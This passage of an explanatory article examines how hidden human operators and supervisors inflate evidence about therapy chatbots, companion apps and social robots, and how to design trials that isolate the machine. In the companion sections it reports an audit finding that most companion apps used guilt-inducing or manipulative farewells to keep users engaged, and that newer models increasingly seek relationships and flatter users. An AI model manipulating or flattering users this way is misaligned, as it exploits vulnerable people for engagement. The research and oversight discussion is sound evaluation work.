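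Most of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Among the exceptions, trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and moderators for Clare and Emohaa reviewed content that software had flagged. In ExpandXR, which uses augmented reality for exposure exercises, therapists controlled the whole session. Most of the studies had no systematic way of looking for harms. If they had, a clean safety record would be fairly direct evidence about an unmonitored chatbot.

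Discreet supervision can be easy to overlook. *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (2026) describes a robot for children's therapy. Children with social anxiety liked being alone with the robot and disliked having a visible camera, so therapists watched through a window in the door, ready to step in. The robot could not fully adapt to each patient, and manual intervention remained crucial. A report that the children "used the robot alone" would match their experience but mislead readers about how well the robot could work without a therapist.

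Therabot's staff read every message, which would be hard to do with many more users. If 100,000 people each sent 260 messages over eight weeks and a reader needed ten seconds for each, the reading would take about 72,000 hours, or full-time work for about 225 people. That is one reader for every 440 users. According to Dartmouth's announcement, the US averages one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, so there would be far too few providers to do the reading. Olisaeloka and colleagues also think full review is unlikely to work at scale and suggest that software should select risky conversations for people to read.

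*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a system of this kind, based on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions. A second language model watches each conversation. If it finds signs of serious danger, it pauses the chat, shows crisis resources and alerts the user's therapist or other treating professional. At lower levels of concern, it checks in with the user and suggests resources.

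The second model is part of the product as long as it ships with it, so counting its work does not overstate the system's performance. The therapist is different, because a company could later sell the same software to people who have no therapist to act on the alerts. Results from the original users would not show how safe that version was.

Some newer trials examine software without a guide. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to an automated therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. The ChatGPT group is a more informative comparison than a waiting list because it helps separate the benefit of the therapy programme from the benefit of having any chatbot to talk to. "Fully automated" may describe only the therapy, so readers should still check whether anyone was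 reading the messages for safety.

### What regulators ask about human involvement

When the FDA's committee met on 6 November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among the states also concerned with the issue. The FDA asked the committee to consider an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It then asked how the committee's answers would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, and if it also diagnosed them.

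For the prescription version, members wanted evaluation in steps, starting with clinicians overseeing the chatbot. They also wanted better comparison groups than waiting lists, and measurements of how often the device misses a safety problem. If staff record every crisis they find and check whether the software found it too, a supervised trial can estimate how many crises the software would miss alone.

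Committee members saw much greater risk in the versions available without a prescription. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records a suggestion that trials may need to show that the autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. A supervised trial like Therabot's could not show this because it tested only the version with human involvement.

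Researchers also need to define "as well" before the trial starts. For symptoms, they can decide how many points of lost benefit would be acceptable. Measuring the risk of serious harm takes far more participants. Even if no serious harms occurred, an unsupervised group would need about 300 people before the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious harm fell to 1%.

The committee also agreed that regulators and developers need common terms for how autonomous a device is. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily had proposed adapting the six levels used for self-driving cars. Such a scale would help buyers, but they would also need to know whether staff read replies before or after delivery, and what happens at night. Members were strongly uncomfortable with autonomous use by children and adolescents, and wanted continuous clinician oversight for them even with a prescription.

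These views come from an advisory committee and do not bind the FDA. Other authorities also expect human involvement. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in healthcare. In their guidance, the World Health Organization and the UK government call for clear ways to pass high-risk users on to people or emergency services. The UK medicines regulator has standards for reporting harms from digital mental health products, but Olisaeloka and colleagues think these need adapting for autonomous chatbots.

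A company could meet a requirement for human oversight with too few staff to make it effective. When a committee member asked how to prevent this, Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step into risky chats, answered that the rules must require enough professionals for the number of users. Brooke Trainum, speaking for healthcare providers, warned that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. Supervisors in a trial may have a hundred participants and a strong interest in each, while a clinic's staff may have thousands of users and frequent alerts. If the trial's staff prevented 80% of harms and the clinic's staff prevent 40%, the share of harms that reaches patients triples from 20% to 60%, even though humans still oversee the product.

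## Reading evidence about companion systems

Trials with a hidden operator are weaker evidence about companions than about tutors or museum guides, because an operator can cover only short sessions at agreed times. A companion, whether a chatbot or a robot, is meant to be available at any hour for months or years, mostly in private. Unlike a course of therapy, this use has no set end, so a trial can't cover all of it. Company claims that a companion eases loneliness, or that people can safely grow attached to it, are about this long private use.

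### Why an operator cannot stay

Clabaugh and Matarić (2019), in *Escaping Oz*, argued that operator control "becomes intractable" when people need long-term support where they live, as many older people and children with special educational needs do. A companion that answers at any hour needs cover for 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs per home. Operators could share homes if users accepted delays, but someone would still have to work overnight. Operators would also be listening in kitchens and bedrooms, and participants cannot consent to that if they don't know an operator is there.

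Most trials of assistive robots are short. Of the 70 studies that Maure and Bruno reviewed, 48 consisted of a single session, three lasted between one and 11 months, and none lasted more than a year. Only six took place in homes.

Short trials miss faults that are rare in any one conversation. Suppose a companion contradicts something it should remember in one conversation out of 50. About 10% of participants would see this fault in a five-session trial (1 − 0.98⁵), but about 87% of users would see it over 100 days of daily conversation (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

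### Home trials without an operator

A few teams have left autonomous robots in homes for a month or more. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (2019), Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues lent a robot called Kiwi and a tablet with maths games to the families of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. Families switched the system on and off as they liked, and software adjusted the games' difficulty and the amount of help for each child. The robots stayed for 41 days on average.

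The difficulty setting took about ten sessions to settle. In a single session, an operator who could see how well a child was coping might have made the robot seem well adapted from the start.

The children's scores on two standard maths tests rose by about half a standard deviation. The trial had no comparison group, and the children were also in full-time education and therapy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the robot. Technical problems limited the other results, and only seven children had enough usable video to judge their engagement. These children paid attention about 65% of the time, with no detectable change over the month. If the homes with the most faults also lost the most video, these seven may come from the homes where the robot worked best.

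Matarić's laboratory was still having such problems in 2026. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, gave four anxious university students a small robot that led them through therapy exercises at home for six weeks. All four had technical trouble. Some sessions failed to save, the robot sometimes failed to connect, and its speech cut out. Yet the three who completed a usability questionnaire two weeks into the trial gave the system an average of 87.5 out of 100, which counts as excellent. A usability score cannot replace a log of faults, because people can like a system that keeps failing.

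In *Co-STAR* (2026), an autonomous robot offered nine people a form of dementia therapy at home, once a day for a week. They completed 31 sessions, about half the planned number, though four of the nine asked to keep the robot for longer. Technical failures such as power loss and unstable internet connections caused eight missed sessions and were the second most common cause. Participants also missed sessions because they had other things to do. One was keen on the robot but preferred to spend time with her visiting grandchildren. In a laboratory, a researcher restarts the robot and the participant has nothing else to do, so neither kind of missed session would occur.

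### What an operator hides in a companion

Memory is the clearest example of how a hidden operator can make a companion system look more capable than it is. In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Asia (2025) describes his job as a paid chat worker in Nairobi. Several workers played the same invented person on different shifts, and each had to read the earlier messages quickly enough to take over without the user noticing. A trial operator can do the same with notes from the last session. The companion then seems to remember that a user's sister was ill and to understand that it should ask about her. An operator would also notice if they had already told the user a joke. Software may store the fact about the sister but never bring it up, or bring it up every day.

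Flattery is harder to spot because users often enjoy it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on how far they tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by claiming feelings or personal experiences. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers commonly train models on people's approval of brief conversations, which may reward this behaviour. A sensible human operator would not congratulate a user who planned to stop seeing his friends, so a trial with such an operator cannot show whether the model would.

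A hidden operator would also recognise a crisis and get help, so a trial with one does not show how the system would handle a crisis alone. Trials without an operator may not show this either, because researchers have good reason to keep people at risk out of unsupervised trials. Kian and colleagues excluded anyone whose answers suggested a current risk of suicide and referred them to the university's counselling service, so their trial provides no evidence about how the robot would respond to a suicidal user.

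Operator-run trials don't reproduce the way companion apps encourage heavy use, because sessions end at a scheduled time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something, or describing the character physically holding the user back. These messages significantly increased engagement. Most research operators would find it odd to plead with a participant to stay, and would want to finish on time themselves.

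### What studies of unassisted chatbots can measure

Researchers can give hundreds of people a chatbot for weeks without hiring anyone to run it. They can then measure how people change, including how attached they become to the chatbot and how they get on with others. If researchers use a commercial app, they still depend on the company's word that no person writes the replies.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot for a week felt about a fifth less lonely just after a conversation than just before it. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but it fell in the control group too. The researchers suggested that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. Even in a companion trial without a hidden operator, some of the comfort may come from taking part in the study.

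Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more, but that measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is reassuring about the average paid volunteer, but it is weak evidence about the few people who might become dependent.

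Kirk and colleagues ran the most precise test of what makes a companion appealing. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added a multiple of it while the model was running:

new activity = original activity + λ × direction

The parameter λ controlled the model's manner, from cold and formal at λ = −1 to warm and personal at λ = 1. Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. A human operator could never be exactly half as warm as usual with hundreds of people for a month, so this experiment is possible only with software.

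In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points, so a single-session trial would have overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold. As the weeks passed, participants felt less understood and became sadder when conversations ended. The increase in sadness was especially marked with the warmer versions, though most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. The model was Llama 3.1, which is now old. People who choose their own companion may also respond differently from people who were assigned one.

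A trial at the University of British Columbia is useful for judging hidden operators because it compared texting a person with texting a chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

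The students presumably knew that their partner was another student, whereas participants in a Wizard-of-Oz trial think they are talking to a machine. A hidden operator could make a useless companion look helpful if the students benefited from what their partner wrote, but would add much less if they benefited from knowing that a real person was there. A trial could test which explanation is right by independently varying who wrote the messages and who students believed wrote them, as Gratch and colleagues did with their health interviewer.

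Only observational studies have followed users for as long as a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, but the links were weak. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and the associated loss of well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations.

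The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being all at the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. The study also lost 63% of its original sample, and those who left may have fared better or worse than those who stayed. Still, an operator-run trial could not have tested how chatbot use relates to time with others and well-being.

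*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already used a consumer robot called Qrobot. Half kept the robot for eight weeks, and half had it taken away. Anxiety fell among the children who kept it, but those who lost it improved more in their interest in other people, recognition of emotions and empathy.

The robot may not have been holding those children back directly, since parents in 11 of the 18 families analysed in the withdrawal group reported more shared activities, such as reading or outdoor play, once it was gone. Parents also supplied two of the three social measures and knew which group their child was in. The robot kept no usage logs, so how much the children used it is unknown. Whatever the cause, measuring only how much the children enjoyed the robot would have missed the result.

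### When people do the companion's work

Asia's account is the best-known claim that people secretly write the messages of AI companions. He earned $0.05 a message and ran three to five personas at once. The company tracked his response speed and user engagement, and forbade him to reveal anything true about himself. He could not refuse or skip a conversation. His testimony is based on his own experience and interviews with seven colleagues, and includes screenshots of job advertisements for "text chat operators".

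Asia's testimony is inconsistent about whether users thought they were talking to an AI. Its preface states that much of his work involved "impersonating and training AI companions". In the main text, he says he only suspected that he was impersonating an AI, partly because users sometimes asked whether he was real, and that the company never clarified this. He also suspected that the company was using his messages to train chatbots. The headline of Wilkins's article, *AI “Companion Bots” Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, gives the firmer version but attributes it to the worker. A later 404 Media article about Asia described his former work as the human labour behind "AI sex bots", without the doubt he had expressed.

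People posing as other people are better documented. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) and VICE World News interviewed chat operators who had worked for one or more of nine companies, and obtained training documents. The operators, men as well as women, always posed as women. The sites carried what the Bureau called "subtle disclaimers" about the messages. This reporting establishes that an industry pays people to play invented partners and has the staff and software to hide a change of writer, but not that any particular AI companion app uses such operators. Asia did not name one in the testimony.

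The home robot NEO, which 1X began taking orders for in October 2025, is a different case because the company disclosed the human help. Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* reports that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it does not know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that these experts control it through virtual-reality headsets.

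The company disclosed much less about how often remote operators would be needed. The NESS (2025) quotes its website as saying that NEO "works autonomously by default", while DroneXL (2025) reported at the launch that every household task still required a remote operator. Both can be true if "by default" excludes chores NEO has not learned, since it had learned hardly any. In 2026, Notebookcheck still expected people to handle some of the tasks in the company's promotional videos. None of these reports gives the figure a buyer needs, which is the share of chores done without help in customers' homes.

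An owner who schedules an expert knows when a person is in control, but a satisfaction survey would still combine the robot's own work with the expert's. If an owner says that NEO is good company and keeps the kitchen tidy, the conversation may have come from a language model and the tidying from a person controlling the robot through a headset.

### What a hidden worker does to the figures

User ratings become a mixture. If workers handle a share s of the conversations that users rate, then

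average rating = (1 − s) × software's rating + s × workers' rating

Suppose users would rate the software 3.5 out of 5 and the workers 4.5. If workers handle 10% of the rated conversations, the average is 3.6. But a company has reason to assign its workers to the customers who spend the most, and those customers may also be the most likely to leave a rating. If workers handle half of the rated conversations, the average is 4.0, even if they write only 10% of all messages. A company that discloses only their share of messages would still mislead readers about how users rate the software.

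Retention, the share of users who stay, is even more sensitive because small monthly differences compound. If the software alone would keep 80% of its users each month, about 26% remain after six months (0.8⁶). If workers raise the monthly figure to 90%, about 53% remain. An investor would see a product that keeps about twice as many users, without seeing that this is partly due to workers with targets for keeping conversations going.

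High retention is also weak evidence of benefit, whether or not human workers are involved. Kirk and colleagues found that people's attachment grew while their enjoyment declined, and manipulative farewells raise engagement by design.

For safety records, the correction for prevented harms used with therapy chatbots assumes that the people involved only prevent harm. That is reasonable for clinical staff. A chat worker who is paid by the message and cannot leave a conversation may also cause some. If workers prevent a share c of the software's harms and cause harm to a share a of users themselves, then

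harm rate of the software alone = (observed rate − a) / (1 − c)

If 2% of users in a trial were harmed and the workers prevented half of the harms the software would have caused, the original correction gives a rate of 4% for the software alone. If the workers also harmed 1% of users themselves, that rate falls to 2%. A hidden worker can therefore make a companion look safer or more dangerous than it is. Nobody can tell which has happened without knowing which messages the workers wrote.

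Rosén, Billing and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*, warn that people carry expectations from a hidden-operator study to later robots, and can lose trust in robots that fall short. If a company replaces the staff behind a companion with software, and the companion stops asking a user about her sister, she may feel that a friend has changed. The company's figures would show this as a failure of the new version, although human staff were responsible for the earlier success.

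User surveys cannot uncover any of this if users don't know about the workers. As with Presto and Nate, the evidence is in staffing and message records.

### Questions for a companion study

1. **Who could write, change or carry out what the companion did, and how often did they?** "Autonomous by default" did not tell NEO's buyers how many chores would need a remote expert.
2. **Where did its memory come from?** Asia and his colleagues kept up one persona's memory by rereading the chat before each reply.
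3. **How many of the planned sessions took place, and why did people miss the rest?** In *Co-STAR* it was about half, and faults caused some of the losses.
4. **Did the researchers repeat their measurements after the novelty had worn off?** Most of the initial advantage of Kirk and colleagues' warmer models had gone by the twentieth conversation.
5. **What did the comparison group do?** Replika did no better than word games, and the Canadian students' chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal.
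6. **Who is missing from the results?** Kian and colleagues excluded people at risk of suicide, and Zhang and colleagues lost almost two thirds of their sample.
7. **What happened to the user's relationships with other people?** The children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, but those who gave it up made more social progress.
8. **Does the study count frequent use as a benefit?** Five of the six audited apps increased use by manipulating people who were trying to leave.

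## Running a trial whose result carries over to the machine

Researchers can avoid problems when planning a trial that readers of the finished trial can only try to detect. The general approach is to make the operator gradually more like the machine, then run the machine without an operator. Each step takes time, money or participants, and the number needed depends on what the researchers want to claim.

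### State the claim first

The claim a trial is meant to support should name the system, the users, the setting, the measure and the amount of human help. "The robot helps children learn fractions" leaves most of these unspecified. A usable claim would be "With nobody operating it, the robot raises eight-year-olds' fractions scores in ordinary classrooms by at least five points more than a worksheet does." To support that claim, the researchers need a group of children whose robot has no operator. If they only want to know what children would ask such a robot, an operator with no restrictions is enough, and they can skip most of the later steps.

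Researchers can commit to a claim by preregistering it in a time-stamped plan that nobody can change afterwards, as the L2TOR team did. For an operator-run trial, the plan should also cover the operator's rules and what counts as a failed session. Gunes, Broz and colleagues worry in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers may follow a bad plan because they expect reviewers to punish any change. A pilot reduces that risk by letting operators find gaps in their rules before the plan is final.

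### Measure the machine's errors on its intended users

A recogniser's error rate on standard recordings poorly predicts how well it will work for a particular group of users. In *Toward Habitable Assistance from Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Epstein, Passonneau and colleagues (2012) measured the error rate for CheckItOut, an experimental telephone system that took book orders for a New York library. Its recogniser got about half of callers' words wrong, and transcribed the title *Map of Bones* as "nah don't bones". The developers had deliberately chosen poor recognition to study how a system can cope with it. But the callers were local college students, while the library serves people with visual or physical impairments, so the error rate for its patrons might have been different.

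The easiest way to measure errors is to run the software on recordings from operator-run sessions. However, people change how they speak once a machine has misheard them, and Drummond and Litman's uncertainty detectors improved when their training data included some automatic sessions. A short pilot with the unaided system therefore gives a more realistic error rate, even if the system performs badly.

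Researchers should record the average error rate and which users and sentences the errors affect. They also need the error rates of any other component that the operator will replace, such as the software that decides when someone has finished speaking.

### Restrict the operator's inputs, then the actions

A telephone dialogue system typically has a speech recogniser, a program that extracts the meaning, a dialogue manager that decides what to do next, and a generator that produces the reply. In an ordinary hidden-operator trial, a person replaces everything except the generator. In 2006, Levin and Passonneau proposed giving these jobs back to the machine step by step.

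Their plan has two kinds of restricted operator. One sees only the output of the recogniser and the meaning program, but can respond freely. The other sees the same output and must also choose from the actions available to the dialogue manager. Researchers would test both operators and the unaided system, improve the dialogue manager, then test all three again, for a total of six conditions.

| | Operator with the machine's inputs | Operator with the machine's inputs and actions | No operator |
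|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue manager | A | B | C |
| Improved dialogue manager | D | E | F |

In every condition they would measure task success, time taken and user satisfaction.

The gap between A and B measures how much the machine's limited list of actions lowers performance. If it is large, even a person cannot do well with those actions, and the developers should look at what the operators in A said that the list did not allow. The gap between B and C measures how much better a person chooses than the software when both have the same information and options. If it is large, the system could do better without any new actions, and the developers should check whether the operators in B chose different actions or relied on context that the software does not use.

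Comparing C with F shows how much the improved dialogue manager helped the system. Levin and Passonneau would also compare that gain with the restricted operator's gain from B to E, to see whether the gap between person and software had narrowed. Conditions A and D are a further check, because neither uses the dialogue manager's list of actions. If their results differ, something else has changed between the two rounds, such as the tasks or the operators' experience.

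None of the six conditions has an operator who hears the users directly, so the design cannot show how much the machine's poor hearing costs. Adding a free operator fills that gap, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free operator | 90% | | |
| Operator reads the recogniser's output | 82% | 8 points | worse hearing |
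| Operator also limited to the system's actions | 74% | 8 points | too few actions |
| System alone | 60% | 14 points | worse choices |

The trial with the free operator overstates the system's success rate by 30 percentage points. Nearly half of that gap arises because the software chooses badly among actions that a person used well, so the dialogue manager is the most promising part to improve. A better recogniser and a longer list of actions might each recover up to about eight points. Even the free operator failed at 10% of the tasks, and improving these components is unlikely to help much with those.

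These figures help set priorities but do not predict how much each repair will achieve. A better recogniser might improve the system by less than eight points, because the software may choose badly even from perfect text. The figures also depend on the order in which the restrictions are imposed. Forbidding certain actions may barely affect an operator who hears everything but seriously hamper one who reads garbled text.

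A small trial can't reliably show which drop is larger. With 200 people in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point drop runs from about 5 to 23 points, and the interval for the 8-point drop above it runs from about 0 to 16. Chance could easily explain why one looks larger than the other.

Suppose the developers then add new actions, and the restricted operator's score rises from 74% to 80% while the system's rises only from 60% to 62%. The new actions are useful, but the software does not yet choose them at the right moments.

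### What restricted operators achieved at the library

The library project tested several parts of this design. In a pilot that Passonneau (2009) reported in conference slides, people who saw only poor recogniser output found the correct book title 70% of the time.

For the later trial, Epstein and colleagues trained nine volunteers as operators and kept the six who seemed most skilled and motivated. These operators could not hear the callers. They read the recogniser's text, searched the library's database and chose from 43 actions, such as offering a book or asking whether the caller had given a title. The software still interpreted each request, but the operators did not see its interpretation.

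Ten callers made 913 calls, and the operators correctly identified 92% of the books requested. The results of a single search included the right book much less often: 58% of the time for searches by catalogue number, 33% by author and 28% by title. The operators made up for this by asking questions and searching in other ways. The most persistent operator asked for the author when searching by title failed.

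The operators were accurate but slow. After six minutes, they saw an on-screen instruction to finish the current request and end the call, and in 63% of calls it appeared before the caller had ordered all four books. Calls to the original automatic system lasted about three and a half minutes on average. The researchers had warned callers that the operator-run version might be slow. Restricting the operators' inputs and actions did not make them as fast as the machine, so a trial like this can overstate the software's accuracy and understate its speed.

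The team then built a new version, CheckItOut+, changing only the dialogue manager, which had learned from the two best operators. In about 500 calls to each version, CheckItOut+ ordered more of the right books and fewer wrong ones than the original. The part learned from the operators accounted for at least 38% of its correct orders. But callers did not prefer it and said they had to pay closer attention, possibly because its many questions made its uncertainty obvious.

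The original system corresponds roughly to condition C, the restricted operators to B, and CheckItOut+ to F. The 2012 paper has no equivalent of A, so it does not show how much the list of 43 actions limited the operators.

### Restricting what a robot's operator can see

A trial of a robot must restrict what the operator sees as well as what the operator hears. In *Discovering Social Interaction Strategies for Robots from Restricted-Perception Wizard-of-Oz Studies*, Sequeira, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues developed a robot tutor that played a city-planning game with pairs of students. They first watched a teacher play the game with students and used what they learned to decide what the robot should detect and do. The operator then received only the software's output, which included the students' facial expressions, where they were looking, who was speaking and a few keywords.

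One trained expert operated the robot for 56 students aged 14 to 16. At regular intervals and whenever the robot acted, the researchers recorded the information available to the expert. They built an autonomous tutor from these records.

Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a restricted operator still has knowledge the robot lacks. Their expert knew what the game was meant to teach and could guess what would confuse students playing for the first time. Part of the gap between a restricted operator and the software may therefore come from the operator's general knowledge rather than better use of the same information.

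A restricted operator's list of actions should stay fixed during the trial. *OpenWoZ* (Hoffman, 2016) describes control software that lets an operator add new behaviours while the robot is running. That is convenient in a pilot, but adding behaviours during the trial would give later participants a more capable robot than earlier ones had.

### Add errors at the measured rate

If the recogniser already exists, the operator can read its output, as Skantze's operators did. Researchers need artificial errors when they have no recogniser yet, or when they want to compare several error rates.

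Stuttle, Williams and Young explain how to simulate automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors in *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*. A typist transcribes what the user says, and a program replaces any word outside the system's vocabulary with a similar-sounding one. The program then converts the words into speech sounds, swaps some for sounds that recognisers tend to confuse with them, and searches for likely word sequences that fit the altered sounds. Researchers can raise the error rate by allowing more confusions or by picking a less likely sequence. Typing usually takes a few seconds, and the program takes another one or two.

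Where the errors fall can affect a trial's result. Stuttle and colleagues compared their method, which simulates sound-based errors, with real recogniser output and with a simple program that deleted, inserted and replaced words at random. They ran all three kinds of text through software that extracted facts from questions about air travel. At the same word error rate, the software recovered far fewer facts from the randomly altered text than from the real output. It did slightly better with the sound-based errors than with the real ones. A trial with random errors could therefore make a future system look worse than it would be, even if the error rate is right.

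Artificial errors can also affect people and software differently. An operator who reads "way to" can guess that the user said "weigh two", but a simple program may not. The artificial error rate also does not rise when a frustrated user shouts or over-articulates, as a real recogniser's might, because the typist still hears the user correctly. It is worth checking a few artificial transcripts against real ones from the intended users before relying on them.

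Operators became much more comfortable with the equipment over their first three or four conversations. If every operator starts with the easy condition and ends with the hard one, practice will hide some of the harm errors do. Researchers can prevent this by training operators until their performance levels off and then varying the order of the conditions. Stuttle and colleagues also suggest letting operators speak freely at first, to discover which actions the system needs, and later limiting them to a fixed set of buttons.

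### Run an autonomous arm at the same time

No matter how closely an operator imitates a machine, researchers need a group that uses the autonomous machine to find out how well it works alone. They should assign participants at random to the operator or the machine and run both groups over the same period. In a school trial, if the autonomous group comes a term later, the children may be older and the staff more experienced.

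Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested a robot with and without a human supervisor in a trial with 75 children aged eight to ten. The children learned which animals eat what by playing a game on a large touchscreen, while a Nao robot gave hints and encouragement. For 25 children, a psychology PhD student supervised the robot, which learned from her choices. Another 25 played with the trained robot acting unsupervised, and the last 25 had a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions.

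On the knowledge tests, children achieved on average 11% of the possible improvement with the supervised robot, 14% with the autonomous one and 12% with the passive one. These results gave no sign that the supervisor's help had improved learning, so the autonomous robot had no benefit to preserve. Without the passive group, the trial would have seemed to show that the autonomous robot could successfully replace the supervisor.

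The game results are more informative. Children found more correct pairings of animal and food with either active robot than with the passive one, and there was no detectable difference between the two active robots. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were six to seven times as likely if the two were equal as if they differed. Senft (2018), in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, reports that both improved on the passive robot by 10 to 30% on the game's measures.

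The autonomous group had to come after the supervised one because the robot was still learning. Senft and colleagues spread the passive group over both periods, which makes it easier to notice a change over time. Continuing a small supervised group during the second period would have been a better check. The researchers also note that a robot giving random or hand-written hints, which they did not test, might have done just as well.

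### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Suppose 50 people use a system with an operator and 40 succeed, while another 50 use it without one and 33 succeed. The difference of 14 percentage points is not significant (p = .11), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in the machine's favour to 31 in the operator's, so the machine could be nearly as good as the operator or much worse.

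Gunes and colleagues rightly urge researchers to publish non-significant results, but a result like this one would not support the lesson they give as an example, that "this manipulation has no effect".

To show that the machine is nearly as good, researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates and d is the margin, the number of people needed in each arm is about

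n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (d − (p₁ − p₂))²

where p₁ is the rate with the operator and p₂ the rate without. The value z₁ limits the chance of wrongly accepting a machine whose loss equals the margin. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, z₁ is 1.96. The value z₂ sets the chance of accepting a machine that really is good enough, and is 0.84 for a chance of 80%, known as 80% power.

If both versions succeed 80% of the time and the margin is 10 points, then

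n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 251

so the trial needs about 502 people in total. With that many, the observed loss has to be smaller than about three points for the machine to pass.

| Situation | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Both at 80%, margin of 10 points | about 251 |
| Both at 80%, margin of 5 points | about 1,005 |
| Operator at 80%, machine at 77%, margin of 10 points | about 540 |
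| Both at 80%, to show that neither is more than 10 points better | about 336 |

The margin needs to be justified by how the system will be used. A loss of 10 points might be acceptable for a museum guide that costs far less to run than a person. But if the operator's help was worth only 8 points, a 10-point margin would make no sense, because a machine that lost the whole benefit could still pass. Including a group with no active help, like Senft's passive group, protects against this error.

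Repeated sessions with the same people do not count in full. If each person contributes m results, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, the number of results is worth only

number of results / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Each CheckItOut version had ten callers who made about 50 calls each. With ρ = 0.1, 500 such calls would give about as much information as 85 calls from different people. Counting calls can therefore greatly overstate the evidence from a trial with a few frequent users.

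### Withdraw help in stages

If full autonomy might do harm, researchers can reduce the operator's role gradually. At first, the operator approves every action before the machine carries it out. Next, the machine acts after a short delay unless the operator cancels. Then the operator only responds to alarms or reads a record of the machine's actions afterwards, and finally the machine runs alone.

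Senft and colleagues combined the early stages with teaching. Their robot began with no behaviour of its own, so the supervisor selected its actions. It learned from each choice and soon began suggesting actions on her tablet. She could confirm a suggestion, cancel it or choose something else, and if she did nothing, the robot carried it out. Although the robot had 655 possible actions, just over three hours of teaching with 25 children gave it the behaviour it used with the autonomous group.

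*LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) turned this into a general method with five steps: define the problem, design the interaction, specify what the robot can sense and do, build the teaching system, and have an expert teach the robot in the place where it will work. It drew on a study in which a professional fitness instructor helped design, teach and evaluate a robot coach. The approach lets teachers and therapists pass on judgements they find hard to put into rules. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) proposes having children teach the robot directly, which removes the need for a hidden operator, though children should not be responsible for stopping a robot from doing harm.

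Winkle and colleagues suggest that teaching can continue until the expert is confident that the robot can work alone. That confidence matters, but it is an unreliable guide to when to stop helping. The supervisor in Senft's study never fully trusted her robot, even though it later did about as well without her on the game's measures. Another supervisor might trust a robot too soon.

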